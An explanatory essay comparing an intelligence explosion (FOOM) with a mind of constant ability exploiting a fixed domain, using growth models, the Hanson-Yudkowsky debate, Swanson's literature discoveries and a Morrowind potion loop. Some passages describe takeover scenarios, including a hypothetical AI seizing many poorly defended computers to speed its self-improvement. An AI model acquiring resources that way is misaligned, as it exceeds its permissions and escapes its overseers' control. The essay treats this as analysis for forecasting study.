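# Intelligence explosion (FOOM) and intelligence applied to a fixed domain: how they differ and which describes advanced AI

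## What is being compared

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, those design better ones again, and the pace quickens until AI is far beyond human ability. The idea dates from the 1960s. Applying intelligence to a fixed domain is a different process that can look much the same from outside. A mind that never gets smarter can still make large, rapid gains by working through a problem or by drawing on knowledge others have gathered. Writers on AI often use examples of this second process to illustrate an intelligence explosion, but it is far from obvious that these examples show what one would be like.

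Suppose an AI system that designs AI systems produces a successor that is somewhat better at the job. The successor takes over and finds improvements the first system would have missed, including better ways to design. No one had built such a system by mid-2026. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic as saying "We are not there yet" about a system that could develop its own successor without human help.

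Suppose a mind learns a board game it has never seen and within a month beats every player alive. Or suppose it reads a large library and notices that a method in one journal solves a problem in another, which nobody had spotted because nobody had read both. Either would look like a great jump to onlookers, but the mind's powers of learning and reasoning have not changed. If it took up another game, just as hard and with nothing in common with the first, it would need another month. The AI designer's second round of work would differ from its first because a better designer would be doing it.

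### Intelligence and capability

An *improver* is whatever makes something better: evolution, a human researcher, a research team, an AI system. A *domain* is the set of problems the improver works on, and it is *fixed* if the rules, goals and available information stay the same while the improver works, as in chess. *Applied intelligence* is the model in which an improver of constant ability makes gains by exploiting a domain or existing knowledge. In *recursive self-improvement*, each gain makes the improver better at producing the next one, whether it edits itself or builds a successor. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that accelerates and carries AI far past human ability. Recursive self-improvement could also continue for years without leading to an explosion.

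Much depends on what counts as the improver. In another text that Cunningham collects, Clark separates a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. In the prosaic version, the improver is a company made up of people and machines. Improvements in the machines can still feed back into further improvements, even though the people may be no smarter than before.

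"Intelligence" is harder to define. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, defines it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is the power to steer events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as the chess computer Deep Blue steered the board towards positions it scored as wins. "Cross-domain" rules out Deep Blue, which could only play chess, as well as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes the engineer from natural selection, which also produces excellent designs in many domains but takes far longer. Yudkowsky does not rely heavily on this definition, arguing that if a machine can invent powerful technologies, it hardly matters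 whether anyone agrees to call it intelligent.

Capability is what a system can get done. It depends on intelligence, and also on knowledge, tools, time and resources. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson says that making an AI "smarter" means making it better at a wide range of mental tasks *given fixed resources*. By that standard, giving the same system more computers lets it get more done but doesn't make it smarter. Conversely, Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) raises the possibility of an extremely intelligent mind with no power to act in the world.

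Hanson's work includes a case in which capability rises but intelligence does not. He modelled an economy in which firms can run software copies of scanned human brains, so buying a computer amounts to hiring a skilled worker. Yudkowsky reports that the world economy in this model would double in size within months. No worker in the model is smarter than a living human, but the workers are cheap and very numerous. For this reason, Yudkowsky insists that a general economic speedup, sometimes called a "Singularity", is a different thesis from the intelligence explosion.

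### Good's argument

The argument for an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched an early form of it. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected science to then make explosive progress, far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

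The version that everyone quotes appeared three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed it into a few sentences, which unpack as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
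4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

If such a machine is possible, steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault, but step 4 doesn't necessarily follow from step 3. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, that machine designs one 5 points better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever 20 points better than the first. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink like this, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that.

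In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise explicitly as the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The argument works only as long as this premise holds, because without it machines improve but no explosion follows. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) attacks the argument at this point, claiming that it rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions.

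Good, who named the intelligence explosion, considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. But in the 1962 essay he allowed that it might have one, and that people might have to settle for "a modicum of intelligence combined with an immense store" of memory, which is a description of applied intelligence. He thought such machines would retrieve information superbly, translate languages, write uninspired music and almost certainly transform scientific research anyway.

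### FOOM and the 2008 debate

FOOM is the informal name for a very fast intelligence explosion, usually one inside a single project. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* gives a timescale of minutes, days or months. The word is not an acronym, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* explained in 2011. It imitates a noise, which Wiktionary's *foom* defines as the sound of a muffled explosion.

The term is tied to a debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky held on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected machine intelligence to matter enormously. They disagreed most over whether a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

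Yudkowsky drew the distinction between the two processes in "Hard Takeoff", a post that forms a chapter of the book. He contrasted constant human brains working on a pool of knowledge with an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, so that the product of its thinking changes the AI itself. He compared the difference to that between drawing the interest on a bond and using it to buy more bonds, and wrote it as a pair of growth equations. In an earlier chapter, he described the human brain as a "protected" level. Scientific discoveries lead to further discoveries, but the brain that makes them remains much as it was when people invented farming.

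Yudkowsky wrote that the returns from constant brains had been, very roughly, exponential or even faster. A steep curve therefore does not prove recursion, since by his account an unchanged improver can produce one when each discovery helps with the next.

He also gave an example in which the two processes interact. An AI is improving itself so slowly that it needs fifty years to finish its planned changes. It then takes over a large number of poorly defended computers, which requires patience with machine code but no great genius. This is applied intelligence, and it doesn't immediately make the AI smarter. But the AI now has perhaps ten thousand times the computing power to use for improving itself, so the slow loop may become a fast one. Hanson's later description of the scenario, in the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, also includes both processes: the AI gets better at stealing resources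 and at making itself smarter. Hanson leaves open how much of each it would take.

Hanson doubted that the distinction was as new as it looked. He pointed out in the debate that economists who study growth already pay close attention to which innovations raise the growth rate and which only raise output, and he asked what Yudkowsky's two levels added. The question is reasonable, and the answer depends on whether an AI's work on its own design behaves differently from other research.

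### The analogy and its four features

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so people argue from events they have observed, such as a program mastering Go in days or a few hundred soldiers bringing down an empire. They treat these as small-scale examples of what a superhuman AI would do. Yudkowsky used the Go program AlphaGo Zero this way in a 2017 post listed on the reference page *AI Takeoff*. He has also objected to arguing by analogy, in a passage that appears in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*. He complains that the supply of analogies is unlimited and that everyone has a different one. One writer, he says, likens AI to nature red in tooth and claw, while Hanson likens it to the farming and industrial revolutions.

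The analogy to test is that a clever agent's rapid mastery of a fixed domain shows what an intelligence explosion would be like. For the analogy to hold, the gains in both cases must be sudden, large and self-sustaining, with no ceiling nearby.

Rapid mastery of a game resembles FOOM most in its suddenness, since a month is well within the range people have in mind when they talk about FOOM. The size of the gain fits less well, because a crushing margin in one game measures ability in only one domain. Chalmers set the bar for superintelligence at a mind as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and humans surpass mice in many domains.

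Yudkowsky introduces the question with an example of self-sustaining gains from physics, though he says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, a few inches at a time. At each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Each neutron now led to 1.0006 new ones on average. For the first few seconds, the earlier rises would have looked much like the last one. In the terms used for AI, the earlier rises were one-off gains, meaning improvements that do not lead to further improvements of similar size.

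Most loops that people have built have behaved like the earlier rises. Hanson's favourite example in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed that a team build computer tools and use them to build better tools. The team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically better at making tools. Hanson and Yudkowsky explained this differently, and both explanations fit what happened. Hanson argued that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the loop was too weak, because little of what the team produced improved the minds doing the inventing.

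A ceiling is the best result that a domain allows, however intelligent the player. The ceiling in noughts and crosses is so low that a child who has learned the game properly can draw against a superintelligence. Chess and Go leave far more room, but the rules still fix a best possible result from every position. Yudkowsky accepts that physics must set some limit on AI too, but argues that a limit far above the human brain would not change his prediction. The room above the best human has to be estimated separately for each domain, so a program's progress in Go does not show how much progress a designer of AI could make.

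## What a mind of constant ability can get from a fixed domain

How much a mind of constant ability can gain from a fixed domain depends on how much room for improvement the domain offers and on whether the mind can find the answers by thinking alone. Go offers far more room for improvement than noughts and crosses, but in both games a player who thought for long enough would never need to look anything up. In medicine, thinking alone can't settle whether a new drug works if nobody has tried it.

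### Closed and open domains

A domain is *closed* if its rules settle every question about it. Noughts and crosses is closed and shallow. Its nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. A laptop can check them all in well under a second, and after that, extra intelligence has no value.

Chess is also a closed domain, but a very deep one. Its rules determine whether White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw, but nobody has worked out which is true. Proof from fixed axioms is deeper still, because infinitely many theorems follow from them. An AI system that proves a long-open conjecture shows that it already followed from the existing axioms, without adding any new ones.

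In an *open* domain, new facts have to come from observation or experiment, which limits how a machine can practise. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews what research on human expertise implies about AI. Sotala points out that a program can simulate chess perfectly, so it can train against itself indefinitely, but it can simulate a conversation only as well as it already understands people, and it needs outside data to test that understanding.

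An open domain is much like a closed one between experiments. A medical researcher with no laboratory can still think about other people's published results, which may imply a good deal that nobody has noticed.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

A rational agent can still have much to gain from what it already knows. Many formal models of rationality exclude this possibility by assuming that anyone who believes a set of statements also believes everything that follows from them. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, and no real reasoner comes close to it. For example, anyone who can multiply has all the information needed to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but few people can name 83 and 97 on the spot. Conclusions are even easier to miss when the premises are known to different people or published in journals with different readers.

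In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge." *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes their usual structure. One group of articles establishes that A influences B, and another establishes that B influences C. Anyone who read both groups could conclude that A might influence C. If neither group cites the other, and no third article cites the two together, nobody may have drawn that conclusion yet.

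In Swanson's first case, C was Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close. A few reports noted that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. Other articles, which had nothing to do with Raynaud's, found that eating fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) brought together 25 articles on fish oil and 34 on how similar blood changes might help Raynaud's patients. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might relieve the disease, which no one had proposed in print.

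Accounts differ on how he got there. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for this kind of search, says he started from Raynaud's and worked outwards until he reached fish oil. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* denies that he searched in this open-ended way. An open-ended search from Raynaud's turns up an enormous number of candidates. When the second paper ranked them by how many intermediate topics they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th, and on a more refined measure it came 1,512th. Although the premises had all been published, someone still had to pick this pair out of thousands.

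Reading could not establish whether the idea was true. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested fish oil on 32 patients and reported the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave each patient twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, chosen at random, then exposed the patients to cold and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, five of the 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack during the test, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

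In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson took the trial as support for his method. But the doctors' abstract gives its own reason for trying fish oil, so they may well have had the idea without him. The medical result has also become less certain. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a meta-analysis of treatments for Raynaud's, included three trials of essential fatty acids and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements studied, though it judged most of the trials to be of poor quality. Swanson and Smalheiser aimed to draw attention to links worth investigating, and never claimed to prove them by reading.

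By 1996 they had seven cases. The link between magnesium deficiency and migraine gained more support than the fish oil link. Swanson found eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen research groups later reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took it. Better software helped with the later searches by listing the words that two sets of article titles shared. The searchers were presumably no more intelligent in 1996 than in 1986. This is intelligence applied to knowledge that other people had built up.

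The number of undiscovered useful connections between specialties may be very large. A thousand specialties form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand form 1,999,000, so doubling the number of specialties roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. Most pairs have no useful connection left to find, and nobody knows how many do.

### The finite pool

A simple model shows how gains of this kind run out. Suppose the existing literature hides a fixed number of useful links, and a team of constant ability searches for them. The fewer links remain, the longer the next one takes to find. If the team always finds links at a rate proportional to the number left, the share it has found by time *t* is

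1 − e^(−at)

where *a* measures how fast it searches. With *a* = 0.5 per year, the team finds 39% of the links in the first year and only 24% in the second. It reaches 90% when e^(−0.5t) = 0.1, which is after about 4.6 years. A team with twice the search rate gets there in 2.3 years.

| Years of searching | Share found at a = 0.5 | Share found at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 63% |
| 2 | 63% | 86% |
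| 4 | 86% | 98% |
| 8 | 98% | almost 100% |

Doubling *a* halves every waiting time but doesn't raise the ceiling. A very fast searcher could still look like FOOM from outside. At *a* = 100 per year, it would find 90% of the links in a little over eight days, perhaps including treatments that doctors had wanted for decades. Another eight days would bring it to 99%, leaving almost nothing to find.

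The model assumes that all the links are equally easy to spot and that both teams could eventually find every one. But a more intelligent team might notice links that the other would never see. Intelligence would then increase how many links a team can find, as well as how fast it finds them.

Suppose experiments also add 10 new links a year to the pool of unfound links. The pool then settles at the size where the team finds links as fast as they arrive, which is 20 links at *a* = 0.5 and 10 at *a* = 1. In both cases, the team ends up finding 10 links a year. If the team becomes more intelligent, it finds links faster while the pool shrinks, then returns to its old pace. To find more links per year in the long run, the team must make the experiments faster or more informative.

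### Limits on what more intelligence buys

The simplest limit is perfect play, which people already achieve in noughts and crosses, but few important tasks have a best possible result so close to human performance. Sotala notes that the size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the slow signalling of neurons all constrain human intelligence. These constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so its benefits are unlikely to run out exactly at the human level.

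He also cites a study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people for decades. About 1% of the general population holds a patent. Among people in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter held one, as did 19% of a group selected for ability found in one in 10,000 people. The benefits of greater ability had apparently not levelled off even at that level. But a patent goes to whoever is first, so a small lead in ability can bring a large lead in patents, and the study doesn't cover minds beyond the human range.

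Chaos limits prediction even where the rules are simple. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses an idealised table on which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least *L* = 5 cm wide. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d* when it hits a disc, the disc's curve turns this into an error in direction of at least 2*d*/*R*. After crossing the next gap, the ball is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, or 5*d*. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, so an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and the ball may miss the next disc. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming much more precisely than that, so no intelligence can predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces.

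Better instruments help surprisingly little here. By the same formula, an initial error of a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces. Cutting that error a millionfold, to the width of an atom, adds only about nine more.

Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that send it back to them, so that it spends little time where its path is chaotic. AI Impacts, the research group that published his analysis, adds that the statistics of a chaotic motion are often predictable even when the exact motion is not. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* makes the broader point that intelligence can be used to steer events as well as to forecast them. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos showed that a superintelligence would be weak, it would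 show the same about humans. That is a fair reply to the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence harmless, but it doesn't change the 12-bounce limit.

In human affairs it is harder to tell where the limit lies, because experts' failure to predict something doesn't show that it is unpredictable. A fifteen-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. But in a later contest, which Sotala describes, the best forecasters, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead.

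Another limit is computational hardness. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 61 million billion routes to choose from, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. The writer Ramez Naam and others cite problems like this to argue that even a far more intelligent AI would get only slightly further than people do. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. By 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

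A mind can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots wouldn't need perfect solutions to hard problems to defeat humanity, only better rules of thumb than people have. Approximation fails for some problems, such as decrypting a message, where a nearly correct key doesn't work. Even then, the essay notes, spies often avoid the mathematics. The US National Security Agency, for example, has intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in the hardware.

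Missing data is harder to overcome. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions where practice does and does not produce real experts. The first group includes weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, who face similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. The second includes stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. An intelligence analyst may never learn whether a judgement was correct, and greater intelligence would not supply that information.

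Sotala replies that a learner can often get feedback from records. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in published grandmaster games than playing live opponents. An AI could likewise test its understanding of people against the vast amount of conversation already online. He accepts that physics would probably need new experiments, but thinks an AI might first master fields that don't, such as mathematics and software security. In his preprint, he concluded that a takeover within days or weeks was still plausible. He dropped that claim from the abstract of the revised manuscript and kept the milder one that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence.

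Records help only with questions whose answers someone has written down. In 1986, no archive contained the answer to whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's. The Albany trial ran for 17 weeks, and no amount of intelligence would have made the capsules act sooner. A more intelligent team might have designed a trial good enough to settle the question, which would have avoided years of weaker trials.

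### A time traveller in the year 1200

Someone with a modern education sent back to the year 1200 would know far more than anyone alive then, but would be no more intelligent. The blog post *cultural accumulation* suggests that a twenty-year-old in 2020 is much better equipped to think than a ninety-year-old in 1200 who had spent a lifetime thinking. The author's acquaintances had claimed that some people, if sent back in time, would have a chance of taking over the world, which the author found implausible.

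A traveller to the past would first have to stay alive. In *Civilization from scratch*, Piekniewski (2019) imagines landing in San Diego 300 years ago, when it might have been an empty coastal desert, and expects that he would die within several days. A traveller who found people would not speak their language and might well be killed as a suspicious stranger. Those who survived would still have to find a place in society before anyone listened to them.

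People also carry less knowledge in their heads than they think. In the comments on *cultural accumulation*, one reader was very confident they could work out how a bicycle fits together, given a day or two to experiment. Another thought such confidence was wild if the first reader could not look at a bicycle, go online or ask anyone who knew. Even someone who worked out the design would still need light, strong tubes and a chain with matching links to build one.

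The philosopher Karl Popper (1968) used two thought experiments to separate knowledge from equipment. In the first, he imagines that all machines and tools are destroyed, along with everyone's memory of how to use them, but that libraries and people's ability to learn from them survive. He thinks the world might get going again after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, so the ability to learn from books becomes useless. The traveller also has no machines or library and can rely only on one person's memory.

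The finite-pool model fits this case quite well. Some modern knowledge could be used with what people already had in 1200. If the traveller could persuade a surgeon to boil instruments, the surgeon could start the same day. Gains like these could come quickly and save many lives, but the traveller would use up most of them within some years. A useful steam engine would require several intermediate steps, even if the traveller knew how the engine worked. It needs a large cylinder bored accurately enough to hold steam, and the boring machine needs better metalwork than any workshop of the time could do. Once the easy gains were gone, progress would depend on how fast the workshops improved, just as the search team's long-run pace depended on the supply of new experiments.

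The conquistadors did not face this problem because they brought their ships and steel with them. An AI system built today would not face it in the same form either, because it would have modern libraries, laboratories and factories around it, though no knowledge from the future. We can therefore learn a lot from the traveller example about how far knowledge goes without tools, but very little about superhuman intelligence, which the traveller lacks.

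## How recursive self-improvement changes the growth curve

In the finite-pool model, the search rate *a* stayed the same however many links the team found. In recursive self-improvement, *a* would rise with each gain. This changes the growth equation and usually makes the curve steeper.

### Reinvesting the gains

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a post from the debate with Hanson, explains the difference with a story about a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. A friend tells him about compound interest, so he buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. He thinks this is recursion, since he has used his earnings to raise his earning power. But the bond raised his income only once, so his total earnings after *t* years are 100,500*t* dollars instead of 100,000*t*, which is still a straight line.

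Suppose instead that he owns $100,000 of bonds paying 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. His holding *y* then grows by 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% a year:

dy/dt = 0.04y, so y = 100,000e^(0.04t)

If the interest arrives once a year, the formula is 100,000 × 1.04^t, which gives about $219,000 after 20 years and $711,000 after 50. By then the bonds pay him more than $35,000 a year. If he had spent all the interest, he would still have $100,000 of bonds paying $5,000 a year.

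Yudkowsky's general rule is that an improver of constant ability produces y = F(t), where *t* is time, and a recursive one produces

dy/dt = F(y)

The recursive version uses the same function, but the input is the total so far instead of the time, and the output is a rate of growth instead of an amount. If F(t) = At, the constant improver's total grows linearly. The recursive improver's total follows dy/dt = Ay, so it grows exponentially.

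Yudkowsky suggests testing how strong a loop is by adding something to *y* from outside and watching whether the rate rises. If the man with one bond unexpectedly received $10,000, he would spend it and go on earning $100,500 a year. If he put it into the reinvested bonds, it would grow to about $71,000 in 50 years. A man who invested only 0.1% of his earnings would also have a real loop, but he might not notice it for a very long time.

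Chip engineers use computers to design faster computers, so there is some recursion in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but Yudkowsky thought its effect was small. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had only had computers from 1998, the next doubling might have taken nineteen months instead of eighteen, and that with computers from 2018, sealed to prevent reverse engineering, it might have taken seventeen. He said he would accept correction from anyone at Intel. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use many old machines at once. If the reader was right, better computers speed up chip design more than Yudkowsky thought.

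He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed, so each doubling of chip speed also doubles their thinking speed. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, then 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. In his equations, chip speed is e^y, where *y* is the engineers' accumulated thinking time, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at the finite time *C*. This loop easily passes the test, because chips from six doublings ahead would make research 64 times as fast.

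Yudkowsky did not consider this scenario realistic, or even very interesting, because the engineers get faster without getting smarter. He argued that a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a human does in one. He also allowed for obstacles, such as chip technology stalling until the engineers have worked on it for ten years. At 64 times human speed, they would finish that work in about eight weeks. But if physics allowed no faster chip, extra thinking speed would not help.

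The rule also assumes that progress in chips depends on how long engineers have worked, not on the date. This can't be confirmed from history, because human brains have always run at the same speed, so engineers have always done one year of thinking per calendar year. Yudkowsky also had to assume that his engineers had faster robots, since engineers who think faster would still have to wait for a slow factory.

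Hanson complained in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" because it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also found the word "recursive" ambiguous. If it meant that growth accelerates, he said, nobody yet knew whether sped-up engineers would be recursive. If it meant a loop in which each factor encourages the next, he knew of such loops that did not accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that by "recursive" he meant only the replacement of y = F(t) by dy/dt = F(y). That definition is precise, but it leaves open which function *F* describes AI.

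### The growth exponent

A common way to describe the possibilities is

dA/dt = kA^p

where *A* is ability, *k* sets the overall speed, and *p* is the growth exponent. Doubling *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p, so *p* measures the returns on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system gets by spending its gains on improving itself again. Yudkowsky later proposed that each side in the debate formalise these returns, so that it could say which historical observations would count against it.

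If *A* starts at 1 and *k* = 1, the solution is e^t when *p* = 1, and otherwise

A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p))

| Growth exponent | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.8 | A at t = 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = −1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| p = 0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| p = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| p = 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| p = 1.5 | 4.0 | 100 | 10,000 |

At *t* = 1, the largest number in the table is less than three times the smallest. By *t* = 1.8, the curve for *p* = 1.5 has reached 100, and at *t* = 2 it becomes infinite.

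This is because each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. At *p* = 0.5, each takes 41% longer, so *A* grows forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. At *p* = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At *p* = 1.5, each takes 29% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

The LessWrong post *why ai may not foom* describes the same boundary in terms of work. It sorts all the improvements an AI could make to its software into batches, easiest first, with each batch doubling the software's quality. If each batch takes twice as much work as the last, an AI that has just become twice as good will finish the next batch in the same time, and growth is exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if the work more than doubles from batch to batch, and faster if it less than doubles.

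Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how economists get a value for *p*. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which has two brakes on research. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as *A* rises, at a rate set by β. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let *A* be how efficiently its software uses them. Doubling *A* is then like doubling the number of researchers, and the exponent comes out as

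p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6, for example, *p* is 1.3 when β is 0.3 and 0.7 when β is 0.9. The values for real AI research have to be measured.

In this model, the chips run more and more AI workers, but the workers don't get smarter, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something like a lower bound, because the AI could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent.

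The row for *p* = −1 shows that a recursive process can be slower than one without recursion. Suppose a designer of ability *A* works *A* times as fast as it did at the start, but each further unit of ability takes *A*² times as much work. Its rate of improvement is then *A*/*A*² = 1/*A*, which falls as it improves. By *t* = 1.8 its ability has reached 2.1, while a system improved by a designer of constant ability, on problems that never get harder, has reached 2.8. Without reinvesting its gains, the first designer would have reached only 1.9 on the same hard problems, so recursion helped, but not enough to make up for the difficulty. Yudkowsky said in his reply to Hanson that "sublinear returns" would make the recursive version slower than the original. Compared with constant progress, this is true only when *p* is below 0. When *p* is between 0 and 1, recursive growth is faster than linear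 but slower than exponential.

### A potion that makes better potions

The computer game Morrowind contains a recursive loop small enough to work through in full. As UESPWiki's *Morrowind:Cheats* explains, a player can brew a potion that raises the character's Intelligence, drink it, and use the extra Intelligence to brew a stronger one. UESPWiki's *Morrowind:Alchemy* gives the strength of a potion as

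(Alchemy + Intelligence/10 + Luck/10) × M / (3C)

where *M* is the quality of the mortar and *C* is the base cost of the effect. The best mortar in normal play has a quality of 1.5, and Fandom's *Fortify Willpower (Morrowind)* gives a base cost of 1 for effects that raise an attribute. Each potion therefore adds 5% of the character's current Intelligence plus a fixed amount. With an Alchemy skill of 100 and Luck of 50, the fixed amount is 52.5.

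Suppose one player drinks each potion before brewing the next, while another brews all the potions and then drinks them. Both characters start with an Intelligence of 100, neither player uses any other equipment, and no potion wears off.

| Potions | Intelligence, drinking each before brewing the next | Intelligence, brewing all of them first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 823 | 675 |
| 40 | 7,046 | 2,400 |
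| 80 | 55,946 | 4,700 |

After ten potions, someone looking only at the totals could easily miss that one process is recursive. After eighty, the recursive player has about twelve times as much Intelligence as the other player.

In the actual game, the potions wear off. The first lasts a little under three minutes, so the player has to hurry, though stronger ones last longer. The only limit is what the player's software and hardware can handle, according to Fandom. According to UESPWiki, a character with Intelligence above 55,000 and very high Luck who drinks a speed potion may run through walls and freeze the game.

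In *Morrowind Singularity*, Zubon described this as an intelligence explosion built into the game's mechanics, and mentioned players using it to finish the game in under fifteen minutes. Zubon contrasted it with two online games, Anarchy Online and Asheron's Call, in which spells let characters wear better equipment, which lets them cast better spells. The designers of those games added diminishing returns and time limits, so the loop soon stops.

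By the definitions used here, the Morrowind loop is recursive self-improvement but not an explosion. The first potion raises Intelligence by 57.5%, but the gain falls towards 5% per potion as the fixed amount matters less. In the long run this is ordinary exponential growth, with *p* = 1. The loop also shows that a domain can stay fixed while the improver changes, since the rules of alchemy are the same for every potion but the alchemist's Intelligence rises.

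A commenter on Zubon's post objected that the player is only manipulating numbers, and that real intelligence may not stack like this. The objection is fair. The loop never slows below 5% because the game's designers made potion strength rise in proportion to Intelligence and didn't make each potion harder to create than the last. An AI researcher may find that each improvement is harder than the one before.

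### Fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky argued that a recursive process would probably either soon stop producing further improvements or go FOOM. He thought a steady climb at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would need just the right law of diminishing returns. The wiki entry *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* collects his statements of this view. In one, he compares the pace humans are used to with livable temperatures, which are rare in a universe that is mostly much colder or much hotter.

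The nuclear pile in Chicago makes the argument attractive, because very little lay between a reaction that levelled off and one that kept doubling.

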